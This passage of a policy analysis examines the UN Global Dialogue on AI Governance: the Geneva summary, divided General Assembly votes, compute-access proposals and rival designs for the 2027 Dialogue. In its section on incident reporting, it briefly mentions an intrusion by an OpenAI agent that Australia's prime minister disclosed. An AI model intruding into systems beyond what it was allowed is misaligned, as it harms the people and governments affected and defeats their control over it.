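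UN officials also presented a directory of help already available to countries. It lists more than 1,000 AI initiatives, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The officials counted 623 capacity-building initiatives from 66 UN bodies, but only 87 of these initiatives involved more than one body. The directory contains 508 AI tools and 498 research products, but only 152 training programmes and similar activities. The officials gave no figure for computing time. If the UN wants to help countries obtain compute, adding the available machine-hours to this directory would be an easy first step.

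EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the written statements from Geneva by the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, while those by the European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. Delegates often called for more coordination but offered few ideas about which forum should prevent AI from becoming a danger to peace. Access to the technology was the common theme across these divisions, and the three scholars think it could produce actual commitments.

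Broad support for access is easier to obtain because the word can mean many things. It might mean a free chatbot, a training course, cheaper cloud services or a national data centre, so delegates can all support "access" without deciding which of these they are willing to pay for.

### The 118 countries outside the main initiatives

Bogantes Zamora also told delegates that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were "not meaningfully engaged" in the main international discussions of AI governance. She attributed the figure to the Panel's report, but it is older. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, traces it to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group that proposed a global fund in 2024.

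The group looked at seven non-UN initiatives, including the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. It found that the G7 members had taken part in all seven, while 118 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in none.

The figure is good evidence that a few countries wrote most of the early texts on AI. It is weaker evidence about the present, because a country could be missing from all seven initiatives and still be active elsewhere. Neither WAICO nor the Dialogue existed when the group did its count. If all 163 delegations in Geneva represented UN members, at most 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 countries attended.

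When she opened the session, El Salvador's ambassador told delegates that effective participation requires skills, infrastructure and money as well as attendance. A larger role in writing rules would not give a country any chips, either. The 118 figure is a reason to hold these discussions at the UN, but it doesn't help much in deciding how the world should distribute hardware.

### The co-chairs' summary

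The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They reported "emerging convergence" on four points, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a short abstract from the UN's digital technology office, sets out:

1. AI holds great promise for development but also has wide-ranging effects, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
2. Lasting gaps in computing power, data, skills and other resources influence which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
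3. Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

The second point is the most relevant to compute. The co-chairs call sustained investment and "access to relevant technologies and resources" essential, which helps the case for an access rule. But they do not say who should invest, how much or by when, so a rich country could agree fully without contributing anything.

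The four points include neither limits on hardware nor reporting of data centres or large training runs. A government proposing such rules in New York therefore could not claim to be building on agreement reached in Geneva. The omission does not prove that every delegation opposes them, since a two-day meeting with thousands of participants leaves time for very few subjects.

The fourth point is also modest, because a convening platform brings people together but does not make rules or check whether anyone obeys them. The co-chairs acknowledged that views differ on the scope of international AI governance and the institutions it needs, so how far the UN's work should go was still unsettled, even in this limited role.

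### Criticism from civil society

Aneja and Gupta welcomed the range of people the Dialogue brought together, but they made several criticisms of its substance.

They first object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good, which they think distracts from who profits when an unreliable technology spreads. This is a fair criticism of some plans for sharing compute. If a donor government pays American cloud companies for computing time, the companies benefit whether or not the recipients do anything useful with it. A good access rule would require measuring results as well as chip-hours. But the criticism is weaker when a government has already identified a use, such as testing models in its own languages.

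They also found that the Dialogue and the Panel's report discussed harms without clearly identifying who was responsible. Guterres's opening speech partly fits this description, because he said computing power was concentrated in a "handful" of companies and countries but didn't name any. Bogantes Zamora named the two countries with the most hardware, but not the companies that own it.

Their main complaint is that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into commitments or hold powerful states and companies to account. They think researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms, so another forum for describing them adds little.

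The Dialogue does lack authority, but it probably could not have been given more. Governments agreed to resolution 79/325 without a vote partly because it asked so little of them, and even the modest declaration in the July draft was dropped. A stronger forum would probably have started with fewer members, perhaps without either of the countries that matter most for compute.

Other groups complained about the process. According to a report by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, academics and civil society groups, participants at a side event in Geneva concluded that the UN had created places for people to exchange views but had not shown how those views affected the outcome. This would be easier to fix, because the co-chairs could publish a list of the main proposals they received and explain why they included or left out each one.

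### From consensus to a divided vote

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, which means that no member asked for a vote. It adopts many resolutions this way. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the consensus sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant to fast-changing technology.

In August 2025 the Trump administration had been in office for seven months and could have asked for a vote on the Dialogue. At the same meeting, it requested a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to vote against it. So the United States evidently did not consider the Dialogue worth opposing publicly at the time.

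The United States changed its approach within six months. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly met to appoint the Panel's members, and the American delegate requested a recorded vote. She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

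| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Creating the Panel and the Dialogue | No vote | | |
| February 2026 | Appointing the Panel | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Russian draft, in committee | 79 | 57 | 47 |

Only Paraguay voted with the United States in February. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. Ukraine's delegate said his country supported the Panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated. The European Union welcomed the Panel in a joint statement with 15 other countries, including Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland. The United States lost the vote by a wide margin, and few of its allies seemed to share its objection.

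The vote in November was very different. Russia introduced a draft resolution on AI governance in the Second Committee, where all 193 UN members discuss economic and development questions before the full Assembly considers them. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft had 13 paragraphs, excluded military AI and called for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it would also affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI for development.

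EconoTimes takes its count of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, from a UN press release. Kommersant and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) both give 42 abstentions, but the UN's figure is more likely to be right. Mills interprets the result as a deep split over who should have the authority to make AI rules. The reasons that delegates gave make the vote look less dramatic:

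| Country or group | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union | Opposed | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN process too soon |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Opposed | Mainly procedure |
| Mexico | In favour | But the UN should respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue |
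| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the second Dialogue |

The European Union, Canada and Australia had welcomed the Panel nine months earlier, so they do not seem to have been opposing all UN involvement in AI. The "other process" that worried the European Union was probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, where governments are supposed to decide the future of both bodies. Russia denied that its draft would duplicate anything. If all 27 EU members voted against the draft, they cast almost half of the opposing votes.

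The 79 votes in favour are just as hard to interpret. Mexico's delegate supported the draft but asked for respect for existing mandates. Some developing countries may have voted for the principle that everyone should help write the rules, which Cuba's delegate defended in the debate. No account of the draft mentions capping hardware or inspecting data centres, so countries that voted for it were not voting for either measure.

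The procedural objections may also have reflected a disagreement about substance. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Sputnik that Western countries had used "various pretexts" to delay decisions, particularly on technology sharing and development aid. He had an obvious interest in presenting the vote this way. But rich countries have been reluctant to promise computing power in other negotiations too, and objecting to procedure is an easy way to avoid refusing poorer countries directly.

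Recorded votes have also become common in this committee. It voted on 12 of the 13 approved texts covered in the UN's press release, which included the Russian draft. Even a resolution on sand and dust storms went to a vote, passing by 179 to 3, after the United States objected to a mention of meetings in Tehran. A year earlier, the committee had approved a text on digital technology by 174 votes to 2, with one abstention, according to a UN General Assembly record. The fact that countries voted on AI is therefore less significant than the 57 votes against, which American opposition alone cannot explain.

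The draft still has to go to the full Assembly, which Sputnik expected to consider it in December. No vote had been reported by early December. The same countries sit in both bodies, and abstentions do not count towards the majority, so the draft would pass if no country changed its position.

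## What the Dialogue could achieve by 2027 and after

The governments that split over Russia's draft in November will soon have to negotiate another text on AI. Ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3–4 May 2027 and must seek agreement among governments on common understandings. The President of the General Assembly appointed them on 16 October 2026, according to the UN's official page for the event, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

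### The calendar to September 2027

The appointment left the co-chairs about six and a half months to prepare for the New York meeting in May 2027. Governments will review the Global Digital Compact that September. The common understandings are an input to that review, so governments can keep negotiating them over the summer if they have not finished by May.

A new Secretary-General will take office in January, and the Panel will publish its next annual report in time for the New York meeting. Switzerland will host a separate AI summit in Geneva in 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) argues that the second cycle "raises the bar" because the first co-chairs only had to write their own summary.

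At the September review, the General Assembly "may" decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. It is unclear what happens if the Assembly decides nothing. Resolution 79/325 has no expiry date, provides for a Dialogue every year and gives Panel members terms that last until early 2029, so supporters could argue that both continue. Chatham House notes that a new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue alone, because the Assembly created it, but could give it a low priority. Since the Dialogue has no budget of its own, neglect could end it in practice without a vote.

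The move to New York may change who attends. Richardson reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* that African participants in Geneva complained about high visa refusal rates, which keep African experts out of such meetings. Many of these experts will need American visas to attend in May.

### What a common understanding is

"Common understanding" has no fixed legal meaning at the UN. Diplomats use the phrase for points that governments agree on without making them law. For example, in 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that states should not use cyber operations to damage one another's critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The General Assembly then called, without a vote, on all states to be guided by the experts' report, and a working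 group open to every UN member endorsed the norms again in 2021.

The norms have not stopped cyberattacks. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, malicious software that crippled Ukrainian companies and public services in 2017 and then spread around the world. Nobody could punish Russia for breaking a voluntary norm, but other governments could point to a standard that Russia had accepted. The talks also led to a UN directory, opened in 2024, of officials whom other governments can contact during a cyber incident.

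The 11 norms came eleven years after the first UN expert group on the subject met in 2004, while Williams and Cha have eleven months between their appointment and the review.

Common understandings from New York would carry little weight unless the Assembly repeated them in a resolution, and even then they would only be recommendations. Resolution 79/325 does not set a voting rule for the consultations. At the UN, "to agree" normally means consensus, so any government could hold up the text. But a government can let a text pass while stating that it does not accept some or all of it, which diplomats call dissociating from consensus. Dissociating is probably the most realistic way for the common understandings to survive American opposition.

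Countries could disagree over standard UN wording before they even discuss AI. The Swiss foreign ministry's review *Rückblick 79. UNO-GV* reports that since 2025 the United States has rejected previously agreed language on climate, the environment, gender and the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development plan. One of the Dialogue's official purposes is to help achieve that plan's goals.

Compute will also have to compete with other subjects. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies child protection as a theme that stood out in the Geneva summary. It also warns that universal membership gives the UN legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every member will accept.

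The mandate permits a passage on compute that invites governments with public AI computers to publish the number of chip-hours they offer to foreign researchers. This would begin a small disclosure norm and let poorer countries compare donors. The mandate also permits a passage recognising "the importance of access to computing resources", but that would be less useful because it would repeat what the co-chairs wrote after Geneva.

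### Six possible results

The table rates how likely each result is, based on whether the mandate allows it, whether it needs American or Chinese consent, and who would pay.

| Result | Within the mandate? | US or Chinese consent needed? | Who would pay? | By September 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary and risk categories | Yes | No | UN staff and volunteer governments | Good | Good |
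| Common incident reports | Yes | Not for the form, but for regular reports from either country | Each reporting state | Fair | Good |
| Voluntary reports on hardware | Yes, as a recommendation | Yes, for about 82% of the hardware | Reporting states and companies | Poor | Fair |
| Links between compute pools | Yes | Only where export licences restrict who can use the chips | Members of the pools | Fair | Good |
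| Funded access programme | Can invite pledges but cannot collect money | Not if donors rent machines | No donor yet | Fair for a small pilot, poor for a $3 billion fund | Fair |
| Binding limit on hardware | No | Yes, from both | Members of a future treaty | None | Poor |

Shared vocabulary gets the best grade because much of it already exists. The OECD (2026) has offered the Dialogue its definition of an AI system, a way to classify systems by their possible impact, and a common framework for reporting incidents. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese government adviser, told the safety session in Geneva that Japan had begun comparing the G7's framework for AI developers with a Southeast Asian one. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the two had some gaps but much more in common.

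But shared terms can hide disagreement about what rules require. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, warned the session that "just a shared taxonomy is not going to cut it". By his account, transparency in one international standard means that a model must be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it means that a company must keep logs and other evidence. Infosys used an AI model to try to match such rules and found that the matches worked only at a high level. Governments would have to compare individual requirements, which would take far longer than agreeing on a glossary.

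The most useful terms to agree on for compute would be units of measurement, because the size of the American lead over China depends on the unit used. Governments could choose one unit, decide whether to count chips by location or by owner, and define what counts as a large training run. Nobody would have to reveal anything to agree on these definitions, and any later disclosure rule would need them.

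A common incident form would be almost as easy to agree on, since governments need to settle only its questions, such as what the system did, whom it harmed and whether the harm is continuing. Getting governments to fill it in is harder, because many serious incidents will probably involve American or Chinese models. But a victim's government can report an incident without asking the developer's government, much as Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion by an OpenAI agent. Washington and Beijing, which have not published a threshold for their own channel, could also borrow a UN definition of a serious incident without giving the UN any role.

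Voluntary reports on hardware would cover at most about 18% of the world's AI chips if the United States and China stayed out. Many of the remaining countries would have little to report, because more than 150 countries have no major AI computing hub, according to figures from the UN's telecommunications agency cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, so governments would often have to ask foreign firms for the numbers.

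A pilot could still work among countries with a moderate amount of hardware, such as Korea, Japan, India and the members of the European Union. They could require companies to report sites within each country, test the reporting forms and find out how much they can publish without exposing military users. This would help prepare for a wider rule, but it would not reassure the United States or China about the other.

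Linking compute pools needs less diplomacy. The organisers could agree on one application form, common rules for data and a way to repay borrowed hours. One per cent of the time on India's planned public GPUs would more than meet Gitau's estimate of African demand. The main obstacle is that each pool serves its own users first, and some American chips may come with restrictions on foreign users.

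Poorer countries would probably value a funded access programme more than any other result of the Dialogue. A legal analysis in EJIL: Talk! notes that access to AI fits the UN's work on development, and pairs that access with governments' ability to set conditions for it. The $3 billion fund has no announced donors, but a few mid-sized economies could pledge the $7.5 million a year needed to rent enough computing time to meet Gitau's estimate. They could do this in New York without permission from the United States or China. A lasting pledge open to every qualifying country would be a very small multilateral access rule.

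The Dialogue cannot set a binding limit on AI computing power. The General Assembly would have to start separate treaty negotiations for that, and a treaty without the United States and China would leave most of the world's AI hardware uncapped.

### Rival designs for the Dialogue

Chatham House favours a proposal from the Geneva meeting that it calls a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Smaller groups would work on particular problems, such as pooling compute or detecting deepfakes. The UN would connect these groups through a partnerships hub, with no new regulator overseeing them.

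Costa Rica's Bogantes Zamora suggested that such a network should achieve "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 Dialogue. This would include common terms, risk categories and incident reports, as well as consistent documentation and ways to test models in many languages. Later, countries could recognise one another's tests and audits. A developer in a poorer country would then have to prove only once that a system was safe, instead of paying for a separate certificate in each market.

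This plan suits the Dialogue's weak mandate, but it leaves the distribution of hardware almost unchanged. Chatham House accepts that the plan cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China, or compete with Pax Silica and WAICO. It also warns that a badly run version could increase fragmentation, since groups that write their own standards may create more standards to reconcile.

Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, want governments to negotiate a single roadmap with six annexes. These would cover tests for frontier models, the integrity of public information, access to AI infrastructure, government use of AI, compatible regulation, and the roles of different institutions. The access annex would connect regional hubs, shared compute and multilingual data, with a voluntary trust fund or credits to pay for them. The annex on frontier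 models would include thresholds for disclosure, but the plan, though ambitious, contains no cap on hardware.

A package like this could support a bargain in which countries that want computing power accept common safety tests, and countries that want the tests pay for access to computing power. But a package also gives governments more opportunities to block one part to win concessions on another. For example, a country dissatisfied with the trust fund could refuse to approve the safety annex.

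Time is a more immediate problem. Camelli and de Mooij proposed 24 months of work, with the last six for drafting and negotiation. If that period is counted from the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, the work would end just as the review begins. They wanted the Geneva meeting to settle the roadmap's structure, but the meeting's four points of convergence include no roadmap or annexes. They also describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", although the second Dialogue has a limited task to seek agreement. A negotiated roadmap is therefore more realistic after 2027, if the Assembly renews the Dialogue and gives it a stronger mandate.

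Sceptics doubt that either design is worth the effort. Aneja and Gupta complain that the Dialogue cannot hold anyone to account, and this applies to both designs. Talk can also take the place of action. The European Union may have been right to object to the timing of Russia's draft, but its objection shows how one unfinished UN process can become a reason to wait in another. Camelli and de Mooij counted 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025, and small countries have few diplomats to follow them.

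Rivalry between blocs could do similar damage. Camelli and de Mooij expect the major powers to use the Dialogue to compete for influence over standards and institutions. They advise the organisers to avoid a debate about technological sovereignty, which would deepen the divisions between blocs. Avoiding that debate will be difficult because many governments want shared compute so that they don't have to depend on American or Chinese suppliers.

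The claim that talk displaces action is weak for hardware limits, since governments were not close to agreeing on a cap before the Dialogue existed. It is much stronger for access to compute, because a rich government can attend and praise fairness without contributing anything. Finlay, who co-chaired the safety session, suggested that each Dialogue measure progress against a shared baseline. For compute, this could be an annual table of the chip-hours each donor had promised and delivered.

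The Dialogue would also need to do more than meet for two days a year. According to IRCAI, an AI research centre, participants at a consultation before Geneva asked for working groups or other follow-up between the two sessions. A working group on compute units and incident forms would cost little, and it could give Williams and Cha finished text to put before governments. That makes minimum interoperability the better plan for 2027, while the access annex would be a good starting point for a later roadmap.

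### Can norms grow without the great powers?

Governments can make a treaty without the most powerful countries. In the 1990s, UN talks on landmines required consensus and produced only partial restrictions. Canada therefore invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban on antipersonnel mines outside those talks. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, but members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in the weapons has almost disappeared.

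The ban also influenced some countries that did not join. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991, though the treaty is not the only reason, because the country had stopped exporting them before the treaty existed. The norm against mines has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia has used mines on a huge scale, the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and five European countries that border Russia have left the treaty.

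The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had much less effect. The General Assembly voted 113 to 35 in December 2016 to start negotiations, with the United States against and China abstaining. The following July, 122 states adopted the text, and the treaty took effect in 2021. More than 70 states have joined, but none has nuclear weapons. The treaty may strengthen the stigma against these weapons, but it has not removed any from a nuclear power's arsenal.

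Landmines were easier to ban than nuclear weapons because many countries had them, most armies could manage without them, and their victims were visible. A coalition could therefore achieve a great deal by changing its own members' behaviour. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they consider them vital, so a coalition without those countries has little to give up.

A cap on AI hardware would be much closer to the nuclear case. If every country except the United States and China obeyed one, it would cover about 18% of the chips and exclude most of the hardware used for the largest training runs. Data centres also lack the stigma that landmines carry, because people use them for medicine and business as well as for dangerous research.

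Coalitions have better prospects with other rules on compute. They can share their own machines without permission from either power, and they can require reports from American companies that run data centres on their territory. They can also set conditions for access to their markets. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that sell general-purpose models in the Union, even if they trained the models elsewhere. This gives Europe influence over what developers disclose about American training runs, which its share of the world's chips could not give it.

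A norm against hiding serious AI incidents could spread the way the norm against landmines did. Hiding them is hard to defend in public, and a company can comply without giving up any chips. Countries could adopt the norm at home first and then demand the same from foreign suppliers.

### Would the Manchester Compact feed the UN process or bypass it?

Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of 19 countries plus the European Union and the African Union. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham, the British prime minister, wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" for a global agreement on AI. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham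 Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). None of these measures concerns the number of chips a country has.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, and its summits bring together leaders who can make promises that working-level advisers cannot. Britain is putting international agreement on AI regulation ahead of its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so its government has a strong interest in reaching one. Chatham House thinks Britain is well placed to rally mid-sized powers because it can talk to Washington and Beijing, belongs to Pax Silica and has ties across the Commonwealth.

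The G20 does not remove the political obstacles, though. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The G20 also works by consensus, and the United States boycotted its 2025 summit in Johannesburg. An agreement vague enough for both powers to accept may add little to what Trump and Xi have already said about human control.

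The G20 has drawn on other bodies' work before. In 2015 its leaders endorsed the UN's new cyber norms, which gave the norms more political weight. In 2019 the G20 adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's, and both the United States and China accepted them. The Manchester Compact could likewise use the definition of an incident that governments develop for New York. Recent G20 summits have mostly taken place between September and December, so there may be time to borrow from the common understandings.

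The G20 is more likely to bypass the UN only in part, taking on the safety of advanced models and leaving access and training to the UN. Both powers might find this convenient, but most countries outside the G20 would lose bargaining power. They could no longer offer support for safety rules in return for computing time, because those rules would be negotiated in the G20, where they have no seat of their own. Korea belongs to the G20, so Cha's government could reduce this risk by bringing the New York drafts into the British talks. Britain could also open the compact to every country and submit it to the UN review, provided it finishes the text before September.
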